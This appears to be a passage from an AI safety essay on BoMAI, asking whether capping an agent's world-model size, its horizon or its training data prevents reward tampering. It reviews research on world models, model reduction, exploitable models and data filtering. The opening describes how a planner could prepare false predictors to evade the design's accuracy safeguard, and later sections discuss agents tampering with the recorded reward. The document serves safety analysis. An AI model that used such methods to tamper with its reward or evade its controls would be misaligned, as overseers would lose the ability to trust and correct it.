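The stored-reward model fails because it cannot work out an action's outside consequences until it has read the action. Free planning also weakens this obstacle. A planner can choose one message in advance, work out its consequences between episodes, and prepare a predictor that gives every other message a reward of 0. A message of 1,000 characters takes about 2,000 cells in compressed form. There is easily enough room for it, because the predictor for that episode has to be accurate about the operator's response to only one message. The false zeros will make the model lose weight if the mentor leads the episode, but the mentor is unlikely to lead an episode late in the run.

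The Space Requirements Assumption does not cover a planner that intends to make a false prediction in some later episode, because such a planner will not stay accurate. The crude stored-reward models fall outside the assumption for the same reason. If the planner's approximate predictor also needs less within-episode memory than the true model, the planner loses weight only after the agent has followed the false prediction.

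## Small world-models in agents that can be built

Nobody can run BoMAI. Agents that can be built usually learn one approximate model inside a neural network, and their designers choose the network's size. They can therefore cap the model directly, without a prior. The obvious hope is that a small enough model would keep the agent ignorant of the wider world, though BoMAI does not rely on this.

### What a competent agent has to know

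Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this kind of ignorance conflicts with competence in environments where the number of states is finite, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

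Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can reconstruct how the environment works. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat P$ be the reconstructed value. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The agent's choices therefore contain an accurate model of the environment, even if no part of its program looks like one.

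The proof estimates $P$ from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on half of all pushes and then swings shut. The robot has to push it 50 times and can choose between two goals, one achieved if the door opens at most $k$ times and the other if it opens more than $k$ times. The robot commits to a goal by first turning left or right. At $k = 10$ it should bet on more than 10 openings, and at $k = 40$ on at most 40. The questioner raises $k$ from 0 and notes where the robot changes its bet. Dividing that value of $k$ by 50 gives the estimate of $P$.

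Each push adds two sub-goals and the opening turn adds one, so the depth is 101. With a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.075$$

The formula therefore guarantees only that the estimate lies between about 0.425 and 0.575. Here the estimate is exact. The robot's failure rate requires it to choose goals with at least 90 per cent of the best available chance of success, and if it changed its bet anywhere other than at 25, it would at some point choose a goal with at most 80 per cent.

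Even an agent that fails often can need an accurate world-model. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 50,001, the error for the same door is at most 0.01. The bound allows larger relative errors for rare events. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 would be about 0.005, five times the true probability, so a competent agent's world-model could give the door no chance of opening.

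Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience. At depth 50, the average error of the reconstructed probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked on average. Because these agents already planned with explicit models, the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, while the evidence that agents built without a model also contain one is the theorem.

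The result rules out less than it seems to, because it concerns information, not size. A random environment like the one in the experiment may take up to 400 numbers to describe, while a far larger world with regular laws might take only a page of code. A small model can therefore be accurate about a large world, so capping the model's size doesn't guarantee that the agent will know little about its world.

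The proof also reconstructs each probability from goals that involve that particular action and outcome. It therefore shows that an agent competent only inside a room must know how the room works, but not that it must know about the street outside. A narrow tool can do without that outside knowledge, unlike an agent that people want to send into the street. BoMAI's intended work falls between these cases, because it acts only in the room but a good cancer research agenda depends on biology outside. The theorem doesn't settle that case, and it doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment.

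### Whether a short horizon already does the limiting

The same paper also has a result for myopic agents, which here means agents whose goals must come true immediately after their next action. The choices of a perfect myopic agent do not narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability.

Suppose a button lights a lamp with probability 0.9 and a lever lights it with probability 0.3. An agent that wants the lamp lit at the next step presses the button. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5. Its choice shows which action is more likely to light the lamp, but not how likely either is to do so. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of $P$.

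Richens and colleagues conclude that world-models become necessary only for goals with several steps. Their theorem doesn't imply that BoMAI's short episodes are what limit its planning, or that the size of its model hardly matters. BoMAI plans over a whole episode, which may have hundreds of steps, so it isn't myopic in the paper's sense. The theorem also gives only the minimum an agent must know, and an agent may know much more. BoMAI learns by predicting whatever it sees, so a shorter episode wouldn't make its model any less accurate about the operator.

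For an agent that people can build, the horizon mostly determines how small a world-model it can work with. A one-step agent only needs to rank its actions, but an agent with distant goals will often fail if its model is small. A short horizon does not make an agent's beliefs more accurate, which is why the agent in the toy case could still pull the lever on its last step.

### What a capacity limit removes

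A designer who wants a small model must first choose which quantity to limit. BoMAI's three possible penalties have rough counterparts in a neural network. Program length corresponds to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Computing time corresponds to the operations per prediction, and within-episode memory to the internal state that the network carries from one step to the next. Capping the internal state does not limit what the weights can store, much as a memory penalty does not limit a lookup table written into a machine's rules. The weights of a network with a tiny internal state could still store information about the laboratory, its owners and its computers.

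Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, worked out how far a model can shrink without losing any accuracy. Their intended use was simulated worlds for testing an agent before its release. The agent has access only to its observations, so a simulation can leave out any difference that doesn't affect them.

The paper's example is a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The paper proposes tracking only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which would take about $13^2$ states. That is slightly too few, because after the robot has moved 13 cards to the bottom, the first card is on top again, and the model must store the order of the colours to predict that card's colour. The corrected figures below assume six red cards and seven black ones.

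| What the model tracks | Possible states | Binary memory cells |
|---|---|---|
| The order of all 13 cards | 6.2 billion | 33 |
| What the robot could have inferred from the colours so far | About 3,400 | 12 |
| The order of the colours, drawn at random after each shuffle | 1,716 | 11 |

The model can drop the numbers on the cards without loss, because the robot never sees them. The last model is the smallest of the three but contains facts that the robot doesn't yet know. That is fine for a simulator, but a predictor that has to work out its state from past observations must be larger. Rosas and colleagues prove that the smallest exact predictor of this kind is unique. It treats two histories as the same state only if they lead to the same predictions for every possible future course of action.

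Shrinking a model this way removes the colour of the corridor outside BoMAI's room if nobody ever mentions it, but keeps any bad news the operator got at breakfast, because that affects his marking. It never turns a stored-reward model into a given-reward model. Each can lose its own redundant detail, but they make different predictions about what happens after tampering. An exact reduction preserves all of those differences, so the designer still has to choose between the two models.

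The strongest compression makes that choice harder to check. Exact reductions with ordinary probabilities sometimes stop short of the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues show that one can always reduce the model further by allowing "quasi-probabilities", such as 1.3 and −0.3, which add up to 1 but can be negative. The resulting model still gives correct probabilities for what the agent sees. But nobody can sample a sequence of hidden events from it or read off what the model represents as happening in the world. An inspector would therefore have little evidence of whether it predicts the operator's entry or a later change to the computer's memory.

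### Spending capacity on the wrong things

All of this assumes that the model stays exact. If a cap is tight enough to force errors, training determines where they occur, and that may be where they do the most harm.

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) showed this in the leading image-based agents of the time, using an environment built for the purpose. The tasks were to make a simulated cheetah run and a one-legged hopper stand. Behind the simulated body was one of 2,500 backgrounds, each a grid of 256 randomly coloured squares. The agent's last action and the time since the start of the episode determined which background appeared, so the backgrounds were intricate and entirely predictable but useless for the tasks.

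DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world-model by reconstructing what it sees, reproduced the backgrounds very well but blurred the cheetah or replaced it with background, especially in positions where the result of a movement was uncertain. Its training rewarded it for getting pixels right, and the background had many pixels that it could reproduce exactly. Three other agents with learned models also did badly, although they were designed to ignore distractions. An agent without a world-model did better, because it learned to process images only as part of learning to act.

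A cap on capacity therefore removes whatever contributes least to the training objective, which may not be what is most dangerous. In a sealed room, the equivalent of the coloured squares might be a clock on the wall or the operator's daily small talk. These could use up a small model's capacity, leaving it with only a crude representation of how the operator judges the agent's answers. The cap also might not remove the outside world first. If outside events regularly affected what the operator typed, a model could reduce its errors by keeping track of them.

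Hutson and colleagues responded by changing how the model's errors are weighted in training. Their method measures how strongly each pixel affects the agent's choice of action, averages this over each object in the image, and gives more weight to errors in influential objects. A tenth of the weighting stays uniform so that the model still learns about the rest of the image. Another component discourages the model from storing information about the agent's own last action twice. They report twice the robustness to difficult distractions and similar performance without them, though results varied considerably between runs.

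The remedy undermines the use of ignorance as a safety measure, because it keeps whatever information the agent uses to get reward. If an agent had begun to attend to the operator's keys because it expected to gain from them, the remedy would devote more capacity to the keys.

### Planning with a coarse model

A second problem is that a planner searches for high predicted reward, so if the model has errors, it may choose a plan whose reward the model overestimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first earns more reward in the real world but the model predicts more for the second.

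The main theorem is that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the world does and models that predict the same total for every policy. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. Any model that ranks policies incorrectly must get some comparison wrong, and the theorem adds that at least one error must reverse the order of two policies, not just involve a tie. This is less serious than it sounds, because the wrongly ranked policies may differ by a trivial amount and the agent may never have to choose between them.

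A second theorem measures how bad the reversal can be, and it is more useful. Let $d$ be the model's largest error about the next state, in total variation distance, over every state and action. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The model then cannot prefer one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ where the world prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$, as long as the agent's horizon is at most

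$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

The horizon here is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where the agent values each later step $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps.

| Largest error $d$ | Safe horizon if $\varepsilon = 1$ | Safe horizon if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

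A model a hundred times more accurate allows plans about ten times as long. Suppose a cap forces a model to merge "the operator is nearly convinced" with "the operator is annoyed", which causes an error of 0.3 in predicting his next action. The guarantee at $\varepsilon = 1$ then shrinks to fewer than three steps.

BoMAI adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps instead of discounting them, but similar reasoning applies. Errors grow by at most $d$ per step, so the reversal in an episode of $m$ steps is at most $d\,m(m-1)/2$. If $d$ is 0.01, that is 0.45 in a ten-step episode and 49.5 in a hundred-step episode, where the highest possible total reward is 100. This is a better argument for short episodes than the myopic theorem, and it also counts against small models.

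However, $d$ is the largest error over all actions, including those the agent has never tried. If the recorded reward is part of the state, the stored-reward model may be perfect in every episode the agent has been through and still have an error close to 1 for a tampering attempt. The formula then guarantees barely more than one step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns environments with finitely many, fully visible states, so its numbers don't apply to a room with a person in it, but a guarantee there would surely also depend on the model's error for untested actions.

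Most plans that exploit a mistake in the agent's world-model fail. A robot walks into a door, for example, and the resulting data correct its model. A cap on the model's memory makes such failures more common, which is acceptable if they do little harm. But the cap is a bad idea when the model is wrong about where reward comes from, because the failure may then be a competent attempt to tamper with the reward.

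### Filtering the training data

A designer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject can leave that subject out of its training data instead of relying on a memory cap. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers did this with open-weight language models, which anyone can download and train further. Before training, they removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve either medicine or weapons. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats.

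The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training. This matters because once a model's weights are public, a safeguard offers little protection if a little extra training can undo it. The researchers also found that filtering complements circuit-breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

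Filtering is clearly the better tool for a topic with recognisable boundaries. It removed the chosen subject and left general ability intact, whereas the capped model in the cheetah experiment failed to model the cheetah. But "the world outside the room" has no such boundaries. Text about offices, computers, money and people's motives makes up a large part of all writing, and an agent needs much of it to understand a question about cancer research. Even if a filtered model resists further training, a capable agent might still infer the missing knowledge or search the web for it.

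Developers train today's leading AI models on broad collections of text rather than restricting what they learn. This text includes accounts of how laboratories train AI systems and how people have tampered with records. An agent built on such a model therefore starts with the knowledge that the ignorance route was supposed to withhold. Capping the internal state it carries between steps would not remove this knowledge, because it is already in the weights.

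The remaining case is selection, where the agent may know all about the laboratory but plans as if its reward were the number the operator enters. A trained network has no list of candidate models with a prior weight for each, so nobody can apply $\beta$ to it directly. The nearest substitute is to penalise the internal state during training and see which interpretation of reward the network learns. The cheetah experiment measured task performance and the filtering experiment measured knowledge, so neither shows which interpretation a network would learn.

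A direct test would train groups of agents in a simulated room where the entered reward and the recorded reward always agree, with a different penalty on the internal state for each group. Researchers would then need to find out which reading each agent had learned, preferably without letting it tamper. The betting method might help, because Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts almost optimally by its own beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. Researchers could offer each agent a choice between goals whose success depends on what a later change to the record would do, and observe only its first move. If harsher penalties made the given-reward reading more common, that would be evidence for Cohen's idea in agents that people can build. However, the betting method has so far worked in an environment of 20 states, and a room with even a simple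 simulated operator would have vastly more.
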